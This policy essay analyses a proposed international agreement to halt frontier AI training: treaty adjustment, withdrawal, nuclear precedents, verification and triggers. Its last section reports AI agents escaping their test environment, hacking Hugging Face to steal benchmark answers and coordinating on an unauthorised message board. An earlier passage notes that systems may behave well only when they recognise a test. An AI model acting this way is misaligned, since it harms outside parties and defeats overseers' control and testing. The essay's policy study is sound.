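1. The secretariat circulates a proposal, based on expert assessments, at least six months before a meeting.
2. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
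3. The adjustment takes effect for all members six months after the official notice, unless they decide otherwise.

If 140 developing and 45 developed countries voted, for example, a two-thirds majority would be 124 votes. The developing countries would have enough votes to reach that total on their own, but they could not impose a limit without the support of at least 23 developed countries.

The members adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995. It took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took about fourteen months. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, a compute cap would weaken almost 15-fold in that time, so an AI agreement would need much shorter deadlines.

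Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement could likewise require ratification for a new kind of limit, such as one on running existing models, while letting members adjust the FLOP cap without ratification.

Limits can be changed faster if not every government has to consent, but a government that votes against an adjustment then has to obey it or leave the agreement. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, reports that some analysts fear that states with few diplomats could be bound against their will, while others welcome a way around the need for consensus. Some treaties let members opt out. Of 20 substances newly added to one such treaty, Australia has accepted none, India eight and China 11. An opt-out would make a compute cap ineffective, because developers could train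 their models in any country that kept the old cap.

Most members would give up more control under the MIRI draft than under the Montreal Protocol. Montreal members can be outvoted, but countries outside the MIRI draft's Council would have no vote, even on amendments to the main text. They could send the Council recommendations, which it could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

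American law is a further obstacle. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an exemption for the pesticide methyl bromide. Members of the Montreal Protocol had allowed the United States to use 8,942 metric tons in 2005, after the general ban began, but had attached conditions. The Council, an environmental group, accused the Agency of ignoring them. The court held that the conditions were not law that a court could enforce, and warned that treating them as law might mean Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body.

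Adjustments have a firmer basis, because Congress wrote them into the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol. A US law on AI should likewise define the cap as whatever number the agreement currently sets. Congress may be reluctant. When it passed a law to phase out methyl bromide, it forbade the regulator to go faster than the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

### What evidence should end the restraint?

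Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. Leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

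Ordinary testing can't show that superintelligence is safe. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 independent uses without a failure. With superintelligence, the first failure might be irreversible, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognises the test. Most of the evidence would have to come from weaker systems, and a theory would be needed to explain why the same methods should work on stronger ones. Experts could disagree about such a theory for decades.

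Under the MIRI draft, the Council would decide when to end the halt, so the United States and China would both have to agree. If they never did, the halt would legally continue, because the agreement has no end date. In practice, a fixed cap would become less effective as methods improved, or one of the two powers would lose patience and leave.

Independent scientists could estimate the risk of lifting the halt, but how much risk to accept is a political question that affects people in every country. It would be better for governments to set the acceptable risk when they sign, before they know who would gain from lifting the halt, than to leave the whole decision to scientists.

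### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has tried a research pause with no fixed end date. In October 2014 it stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread. The pause followed recent accidents with anthrax and other pathogens in government laboratories, and was to last until officials had assessed the risks and adopted a policy. They lifted it in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of risky projects seeking its funding.

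The pause ended because officials had completed a procedure, although scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause. An AI agreement could use a similar condition, such as a working licensing system. Governments could meet that condition much sooner than one that requires scientific consensus, but it would give them far less assurance that superintelligence was safe.

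The pause was also much easier to run than an AI halt would be. One government was withholding its own money, so it did not have to inspect private or foreign laboratories and could resume funding without anyone else's consent. Even so, the pause lasted 38 months, and officials exempted ten of the 21 projects they had stopped.

### Does the MIRI draft have an exit plan?

Some critics say the MIRI draft doesn't explain how the world would get from a halt to safe superintelligence. They would rather keep building stronger models slowly, under international supervision, for as long as people can control them. Such models could help with safety research, and experiments on them might teach researchers more than extra years of work on weak ones. They also doubt that a halt would last for decades, so they want to use the time it provides quickly. They think a broad research ban would waste much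 of that time.

Defenders of the draft reply that the Council it creates could change the rules. The Council could permit a stronger system once researchers made a convincing case that it was safe, and officials would know far more by then than anyone drafting a treaty today. Scher and colleagues also consider relying on AI to do the safety research an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems capable of it may be neither trustworthy nor controllable.

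The critics are right that the draft is incomplete. It establishes who could end the halt, but the conditions for doing so appear only as suggestions in the accompanying discussion. Its authors also sketch a six-stage path, in which the world works on the obstacles to safe superintelligence in the fifth stage and applies the solutions in the sixth, but they say little about how anyone would know that the fifth was complete. The agreement could require the Council to publish a research plan and to vote on each condition at the three-yearly review. That would not guarantee that the halt would end, but it would force both governments to explain which conditions they thought were still unmet.

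### Could the institution abuse its power?

Under the MIRI draft, the US and Chinese governments would write the rules, choose the chief administrator, receive all the information and judge complaints, including those about themselves. Even a university in India or Brazil would need permission from both governments for a medium-sized training run.

The agreement would also entrench companies that already own frontier models, because they could keep selling them while the cap stopped newcomers from training competing models. Governments could limit this advantage by regulating prices or requiring the owners to license their models to other firms.

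The threat to privacy depends on how fast the cap weakens. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, governments would have to lower the draft's 16-chip limit on unmonitored hardware to the speed of a single gaming card within two years to keep the same protection. At threefold a year, they would reach that point in about four years. Any further cut would bring home computers under monitoring.

Scher and colleagues propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their draft also bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from a training site and requires the technical body to log its access to training data.

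These rules protect trade secrets better than they protect people from the two governments in charge. The agreement would be safer with an independent tribunal, where companies, researchers and smaller countries could challenge a refusal and get written reasons for it. The draft also does not stop the Director-General from reissuing a 30-day emergency change after it lapses, and the agreement should forbid this.

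## What would keep governments from leaving?

The MIRI draft has no end date, but its Article XV lets any member leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats legal rules on termination as central to what makes an agreement binding. This clause makes the agreement much less binding, because the government that wants to leave judges for itself whether the events were extraordinary. The wording is standard in arms control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found none that defines when its purpose has been achieved. Their termination rules mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

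### The legal exits

Notice periods for withdrawal vary a lot. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, the Outer Space Treaty requires one year, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a member leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all the parties consent. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause, and the UN replied that every other member would have to agree. North Korea is still legally a member, but membership has not noticeably changed how it treats its people.

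A treaty can also expire on a fixed date, and a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend it. A party can also argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally to justify leaving. It has to show that nobody foresaw the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks an AI agreement would most likely meet this test if a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators who have discussed that possibility have foreseen it, so they should write a rule for it instead of relying on this argument.

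### How four nuclear commitments ended

| Treaty | Years in force | How it ended | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The US left on six months' notice | New missile threats from terrorists and "rogue" states |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, for North Korea | 1985–2003 | North Korea left on one day's notice | American hostility and nuclear inspectors' demands |
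| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The US left on six months' notice | A Russian violation |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired | The US wanted a treaty that covered more weapons |

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001, President Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw, without accusing Russia of cheating. His note to Moscow, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction. Better verification would not have saved the treaty, because the United States no longer wanted to limit its missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and a day later Russia abandoned START II, a separate treaty on long-range missiles (Acronym Institute's *US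 Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002)). An AI agreement could fail in the same way if one of its two leading members came to worry most about a third country.

North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see sites it had not declared. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and announced that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*). The treaty requires three months' notice so that the UN Security Council has time to respond. During the negotiations, Brazil complained that involving the Council narrowed the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed (Bunn and Rhinelander,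 *NPT Withdrawal*). China blocked Council action in both 1993 and 2003. North Korea has since tested six nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 it repeated that the treaty does not bind it (AFP, *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026).

An AI agreement could prevent the one-day trick by restarting the notice period whenever a government revives a suspended notice. It could also adopt Germany's 2004 proposal that a country in breach lose the right to withdraw. At the same meeting, France proposed that a country that leaves return the equipment and materials it received as a member. Bunn and Rhinelander doubt that North Korea would have had to return much, because it had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably mined its own uranium. A return rule for AI would also have a limited effect, because a government could return chips but its engineers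 would keep what they had learned.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The right to inspect each other's sites ended in 2001, but the ban on such missiles continued, and the United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden missile by the end of that decade. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and suspended its own obligations at once. It used the six-month notice period to make parts for a new missile, which it tested 16 days after the treaty ended. American officials also disliked that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. An AI agreement should allow inspections for as long as its limits apply.

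New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, and they used its only permitted extension in 2021 (Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. *Life after New START* reports that the United States protested that the treaty did not allow suspension, then stopped its own data exchanges. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, and Trump called it "badly negotiated" (DW).

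After New START expired on 5 February 2026, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. The treaty's inspections have ended, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that the loss of information encourages each side to plan for the worst. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards new limits (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). Informal restraint would be much weaker for AI, because satellites can detect missile silos but not training runs. New START also shows the danger of a fixed end date, since it ended without any government deciding to end it. Under an agreement that continued unless a member objected, a government would at least have to take the blame for ending it.

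The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, although either party could have left on six months' notice, so an easy legal exit doesn't necessarily make a treaty short-lived.

### Do flexible terms make agreements last?

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements registered with the UN. She found that states tend to give an agreement a limited duration, and so a way out, when they are unsure who will gain most. They can then see how the agreement works and renegotiate. For example, negotiators gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty an initial term of 25 years because countries such as West Germany and Italy worried about being locked into a bad bargain. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

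This explains governments' choices better than it shows whether those choices work. Comparing how long flexible and rigid treaties last wouldn't show that either, because governments probably put the most exit options into the agreements that worry them most.

Escape clauses, which let a member break a rule temporarily without leaving, have a clearer logic. Suppose a trade agreement is worth 3 a year to a country, but in an occasional bad year compliance costs it 10. Without an escape clause, the country may leave for good in the first bad year. If it can buy a year's exemption for 2, it is better off doing that and remaining a member. The exemption must cost something, because otherwise the country will claim one every year. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument formally in 2001.

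The escape clauses used in trade agreements would work poorly for a cap on frontier training. A government can remove an emergency tariff the next year, but a model trained during an exemption still exists when the exemption ends. Escape clauses would suit reporting deadlines or a shortage of chips for hospitals much better.

Koremenos's finding is more useful, because the United States and China can't know which of them a halt would favour. Finke recommends a first term of five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties still can't agree on how to relax the limits. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for that, and that everyone who wants the agreement to end knows when to lobby.

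### Keeping a promise that costs nothing

States obey most of their treaties most of the time, usually without any threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded that enforcement matters little, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. A deep agreement, one that requires a large change in behaviour, creates a bigger temptation to cheat and so needs stronger enforcement.

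New START fits this argument. When it took effect in February 2011, Russia had 1,537 warheads and 521 launchers that counted towards the limits, so it already complied with both. The INF Treaty required much deeper cuts, and Russia eventually violated it. Two cases are weak evidence, and the Montreal Protocol achieved both deep cuts and high compliance. However, companies had already found substitutes by then, and trade measures backed the agreement.

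A ban on frontier training would require companies and governments to stop doing something on which they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. By contrast, most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's roughly 190 members never wanted nuclear weapons, so its record is less encouraging than it looks. Even if the United States and China fully respect their November understanding on military AI, we would learn little about whether they would respect a compute cap.

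### Tying an American president's hands

An American president can make a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The president can also make an executive agreement, either alone or with simple majorities in both chambers of Congress.

In the United States, an agreement made by the president alone is the easiest to reverse. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Donald Trump withdrew in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026.

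The Senate's consent doesn't legally prevent a withdrawal, though. Senators approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and Bush withdrew from it without asking them. In June 2002, 31 members of the House sued to stop him, according to an article on the website of the Russian party Yabloko. A federal judge dismissed the case that December. The Supreme Court had likewise declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979.

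The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) that American treaties last longer than executive agreements. This may be because a treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, so it has supporters in both parties when the White House changes hands. But this also lets 34 senators block an agreement that most of the country wants. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, when it got only 48 votes.

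Congress could also bar a president from leaving the agreement unilaterally, as it did for NATO in 2023. Nobody has tested that law in court. In 2020 the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required, and the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional.

An implementing statute is probably the better safeguard, because a president who leaves a treaty cannot repeal the American law that carries it out. If that law defines the compute cap as whatever number the agreement currently sets, companies could argue that no cap exists once the United States leaves. Congress should provide that the last number stays in force until Congress changes it. A president could still decline to enforce the law. American senators may also point out that China's leaders face no comparable obstacle, since their legislature does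 not defy them.

### Hardware that a departing government can't use

A government is less likely to leave if it can't take its computing capacity with it.

| Measure | What happens to a government that leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender or destruction of chips | It has to acquire a new stock | It has to cooperate |
| Mutual kill switches | Its rival can disable its chips immediately | A hacker or a false alarm could trigger them |
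| Expiring licences | Its chips stop when the others stop renewing | They protect only new chips, and only if the locks hold |
| Chips in third countries | The host can seize or destroy them | The host may take its side |

The MIRI draft relies on surrender, requiring a departing government to hand over its chip-making equipment and every cluster above the registration threshold during the notice period, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They mention the other three measures as options for governments that want stronger guarantees.

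It seems unrealistic to expect the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, to surrender their chips. The United States would have to give up chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and anyone who tried to take them by force would be attacking a nuclear power. Article XV also doesn't suspend a departing Council member's vote, so either country might veto the arrangements for its own chips.

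Expiring chip licences look better because they need no cooperation from the government that is leaving. If each licence lasted 30 days, that country's chips would stop working within a month. But a rival could refuse to renew the licences during a quarrel over tariffs, cutting off hospitals and banks. Requiring approval from any three of five licensing countries would reduce this danger, although negotiating which five would be difficult.

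### Who would miss the treaty?

The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* argues that a country which sees few benefits from membership loses little by leaving. Companies and voters who see few benefits also lose little if their country leaves.

Businesses can defend a treaty effectively. In 1997 American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it restricts trade with non-members. They warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

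Companies that already own frontier models could help keep governments in an AI agreement, because a training cap protects them from new competitors. Inspection firms and makers of secure chips would also have reason to support the agreement, since their business would depend on it. The drawback is that these businesses might defend the limits even after the danger had passed. Other companies would press governments to leave, especially chip designers whose sales had fallen.

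Voters are harder to rely on. In a 2014 survey experiment on trade agreements, the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin found that news of a broken agreement mattered mainly to Americans without strong opinions on trade, while the rest cared about the policy itself. If AI is similar, a formal promise would influence undecided voters but not win over people who want faster development. Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that most countries have little polling. In China, citizens could not vote out a government that left the agreement.

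### Twelve months' notice, step by step

Suppose a member with a million H100-equivalents in monitored data centres gives notice of withdrawal under the MIRI draft. It remains bound by every limit for a year, but it can legally prepare by building power stations and empty data centres, collecting training data, and hiring engineers for permitted work. According to Finke, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the buildings could be ready well before the member leaves.

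Japan used the Washington Naval Treaty's two-year notice period this way after giving notice in December 1934. Japanese designers were already working on the battleship *Yamato*, which would be nearly twice the permitted size, and shipbuilders began construction within a year of the treaty's end.

The other members can use the year to negotiate, cut off chip sales and count the departing state's hardware. The surrender protects them more if it happens early, but Article XV sets no monthly schedule. If the departing government hands over its chips at a steady rate, it still has 500,000 after six months. Running at 40% of top speed, those chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in six days. After eleven months it has about 83,000 left, enough to complete the run in 35 days. The run would take a year only after the government had given up more than 99% of its chips. Inspectors should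 therefore disconnect the large clusters in the first week and remove them later.

A government that doesn't intend to comply could expel the inspectors on the first day and finish the same run in three days. The notice period can't prevent that, but everyone would know immediately that the government had broken the agreement. A more careful government would hide 16,000 chips before giving notice, cooperate with the inspectors, and complete the run in about six months. A notice of withdrawal should therefore trigger a new search for undeclared chips, as well as the handover of declared ones.

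Finke prefers four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. He worries about a different danger, that an outsider will suddenly get enough chips to catch up and the members will need to respond before it finishes its data centres. Both concerns are reasonable, and an agreement could address them by letting the members jointly relax the limits when an outsider gets close, while still requiring twelve months' notice from a government that leaves on its own.

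### Would a halt end in a sudden jump?

One of the main objections to any halt is that chips and ideas accumulate while it lasts. When it ends, developers can use them all at once, and capabilities jump past levels that researchers have had no chance to study.

If computing capacity doubles every six months during a two-year pause, as in Gan's model, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, developers could jump to 144 times (16 × 9) as much effective compute when the pause ends. Without a pause, they would have reached the same level in four six-month steps of about 3.5-fold each, and could have tested their models after each step.

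Defenders of a halt can correctly reply that, under these assumptions, developers would have reached the same level by then anyway, so the pause would add no capability and would give safety researchers two more years. But this doesn't answer the complaint about suddenness, because researchers might learn more from four successive generations of models than from two years with the old ones.

A better reply is that the size of the jump depends on what the agreement restrains. If governments also stopped the stock of chips from growing, and a research ban slowed the improvement in methods to 1.26-fold a year, the jump after two years would be only 1.6-fold. The objection is therefore much stronger against a simple pause on training, like the one the 2023 letter requested, than against the MIRI draft, though the simple pause is unfortunately the easiest to agree on.

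Governments could also lift the limits gradually, as Finke proposes. Chips and methods would keep improving in the meantime, which lengthens the process. If the cap rose 3.5-fold every six months, it would only keep pace with these improvements, and the 144-fold gap would remain. To close the gap in two years, the cap would have to rise about 12-fold every six months, which is a large step but still far smaller than closing the gap all at once.

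A gradual release requires the members to stay in the agreement until the release is complete. If the agreement collapses because one of them leaves, the others will probably use all the chips they have. Even a 3% chance of collapse each year means a chance of about 14% over five years and 60% over thirty. Anyone planning a halt of several decades should therefore limit the growth of chips from the beginning, when the members still agree, instead of counting on an orderly end.

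## What has to be prepared before governments are ready to sign?

An agreement can't restrain anyone until governments have negotiated and ratified it, which usually takes years. The table shows how long four treaties took, and when an AI agreement would take effect if talks opened on 1 January 2027 and the process took as long.

| Treaty | Opening of talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | An AI agreement at the same speed |
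|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 weeks | 9 weeks | March 2027 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 9 months | 16 months | February 2029 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nearly 3 years | 20 months | July 2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 13 years | 4 years | Early 2044 |

These times depend on which event is counted as the start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's time is counted from the first American draft in August 1965, although Ireland had proposed the idea in 1958. The Partial Test Ban Treaty's is counted from the final talks in Moscow, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating on and off since October 1958. Even this fast treaty took five years if those earlier talks are included.

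### How soon could AI take over AI research?

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

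The estimated dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from the full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. The latest comes from extrapolating the productivity gains that employees report. Even if the latest date is right, an agreement negotiated as quickly as the Montreal Protocol would come about seven months too late.

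The forecasts are less solid than their agreement suggests, because METR's estimate for one company influenced them most. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The group's own model had also just failed badly, and it could be wrong again in either direction. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change, and even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers.

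Other forecasters also expect fast progress. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Faster forecasts have been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress.

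AI progress could still stall. Anthropic considers this unlikely, but acknowledges that more compute and data may not produce better judgment about which research to pursue, and that energy or chips may run short. A stall would give governments time for an ordinary negotiation.

### What makes a treaty fast?

The negotiators in Moscow finished the 1963 test ban treaty quickly because they left out underground tests. Banning those required inspections on each other's territory, and the two sides could not agree on how many: the Soviet Union had offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It also helped that the Americans and British had published a draft of such a treaty in August 1962, and that only three governments had to ratify the final treaty for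 it to take effect.

An AI agreement could start with what governments can already detect, such as very large data centres, as the nuclear test ban did. The drawback is that countries may shift to activities the agreement doesn't cover. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

Governments can also apply a treaty before it formally takes effect. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

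Governments can start a pause without a treaty. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958, while they were still negotiating, and did not test for almost three years. Then the Soviet Union resumed and exploded more than 50 devices in little over two months, which it could not have done without long preparation. An informal pause can start at once, but it needs inspections soon afterwards.

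### The case for building the option first

In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, Marina Favaro and Clark argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Quartz (2026) reports that Clark compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

Their main argument is that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and "we don't have that long". The length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. If that continued for the 25 months that the Montreal Protocol took, task length would grow about 76-fold, and the agreement might no longer fit the technology it was written for.

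Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They don't answer these questions, but Anthropic has promised to research the systems a pause would need and to hold discussions with policymakers and other companies.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed on 28 July and asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These signatories made up about 4% of the three workforces, though they included many of the companies' most senior researchers. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

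The petition's signatories disagree about whether AI needs slowing down now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option. Mowshowitz argues that governments should prepare early, because those that wait until they need to slow down will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

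The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has pointed out that the petition doesn't define the mechanisms it calls for.

### Which preparations come first?

| Preparation | What it depends on | Who could start now | Under way in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Money and access to chips | Governments, chip makers, AI companies | Small grants, prototypes and trials |
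| Chip records | A common format | Chip makers, cloud companies, export control offices | A US bill covering exported chips |
| Legal authority | A rough idea of the limits and inspections | Legislatures | Bills in Congress, none of them enacted |
| Trained inspectors | Methods to teach and legal access | National AI institutes, nonprofits such as METR | Six METR staff at Anthropic |
| Draft text | Knowledge of what inspectors can check | Foreign ministries, researchers | Drafts by nonprofits |
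| Agreed triggers | Measurements that both sides trust | AI companies, the US-China dialogue | Each company sets its own |

Verification research comes first because it determines what a treaty can usefully forbid. It can start before there is political agreement. In 1976, during the Cold War, an international group of scientists began designing a network to detect nuclear tests by their seismic waves. They had tested it several times before governments finished the text of the comprehensive test ban in 1996.

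American and Chinese scientists could start similar work on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, recommends bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks between the two countries and giving Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center a leading role. It suggests working with Britain and Japan if China won't take part.

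Recording AI chips is the most urgent preparation because the records are much harder to reconstruct later. If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent rate, each month of delay adds unregistered chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Chip makers and cloud companies could agree on a common record of serial numbers and owners without waiting for a law.

A lack of legal authority can delay a treaty's implementation even after it takes effect. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law needed to inspect private companies until October 1998. Inspectors first visited an American chemical company in 2000.

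The convention's organisers did better with inspectors, whom they began training before the convention took effect, and the first inspections started within weeks of that date. An AI agreement wouldn't need many inspectors inside companies. Six at each of a dozen frontier developers would make 72, or 144 if the United States and China each insisted on their own team. But few people have the necessary skills, and the companies can pay them far more than a treaty body could.

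Diplomats can draft a text at any time and leave the numerical limits blank. They had plenty of opportunities to discuss one in 2026. Within about six weeks, the G7 leaders met AI executives and all 193 UN members were invited to a new dialogue on AI governance (Brookings, 2026). But Brookings also describes a widening divide that summer between the United States and China, the two governments that would have to agree on the limits.

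Doing some of this work in parallel would save a lot of time. Suppose the research takes 18 months, training inspectors takes 12, and drafting and ratifying the treaty takes 18. Done one after another, these steps would take four years. If diplomats start drafting on the first day and inspectors begin training after a year of research, everything would be ready in two years.

### What should trigger a slowdown?

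One possible trigger is the speed of AI research. Suppose the agreement applied once a company was improving its models at twice the historical rate. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was almost exactly that, but the range of plausible figures was wide, so the United States and China could disagree in good faith about whether the company had reached that rate.

An incident is easier to recognise. The agreement could apply, for example, when an AI model breaks into an outside company's computers without permission. But somebody still has to declare that it has happened. OpenAI's safety policy says that if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, the company will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the July incident at Hugging Face may have crossed that threshold. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and nobody else has the authority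 to decide.

Negotiators could reduce the harm from false alarms by dividing the response to a warning into two stages. Suppose a 30-day standstill does 1 unit of harm, a halt of several years does 50, and ignoring a genuine warning does 100. The standstill is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is genuine exceeds 1%, while the long halt requires a chance above 50%. The agreement could therefore require an automatic standstill and inspections after a weak signal, and governments would decide on a longer halt after seeing what the inspectors found.

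Developers have a reason to hurry if they can foresee the event that will trigger a limit. The United States carried out 37 nuclear tests in the seven weeks before the 1958 testing moratorium. AI companies might similarly start their largest training runs just before they expect a limit, so the agreement should also cover runs already in progress.

### What did the Hugging Face incident change?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its tests. About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington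 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A law that required approval only before release would not have covered it. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a small outside investigation, in which three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity.

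In response to the incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, according to Fortune (2026), although both were also reportedly working on more powerful ones. Amodei cited the incident in his call for pacing and argued that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

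Politicians reacted too, but they have not yet agreed on any limits. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers from several states called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Three weeks later the United States and China announced their channel for reporting serious AI incidents. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack had anything to do with this.

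People also drew opposite lessons from the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". Someone who takes that view may oppose an agreement that restricts who can build powerful models.

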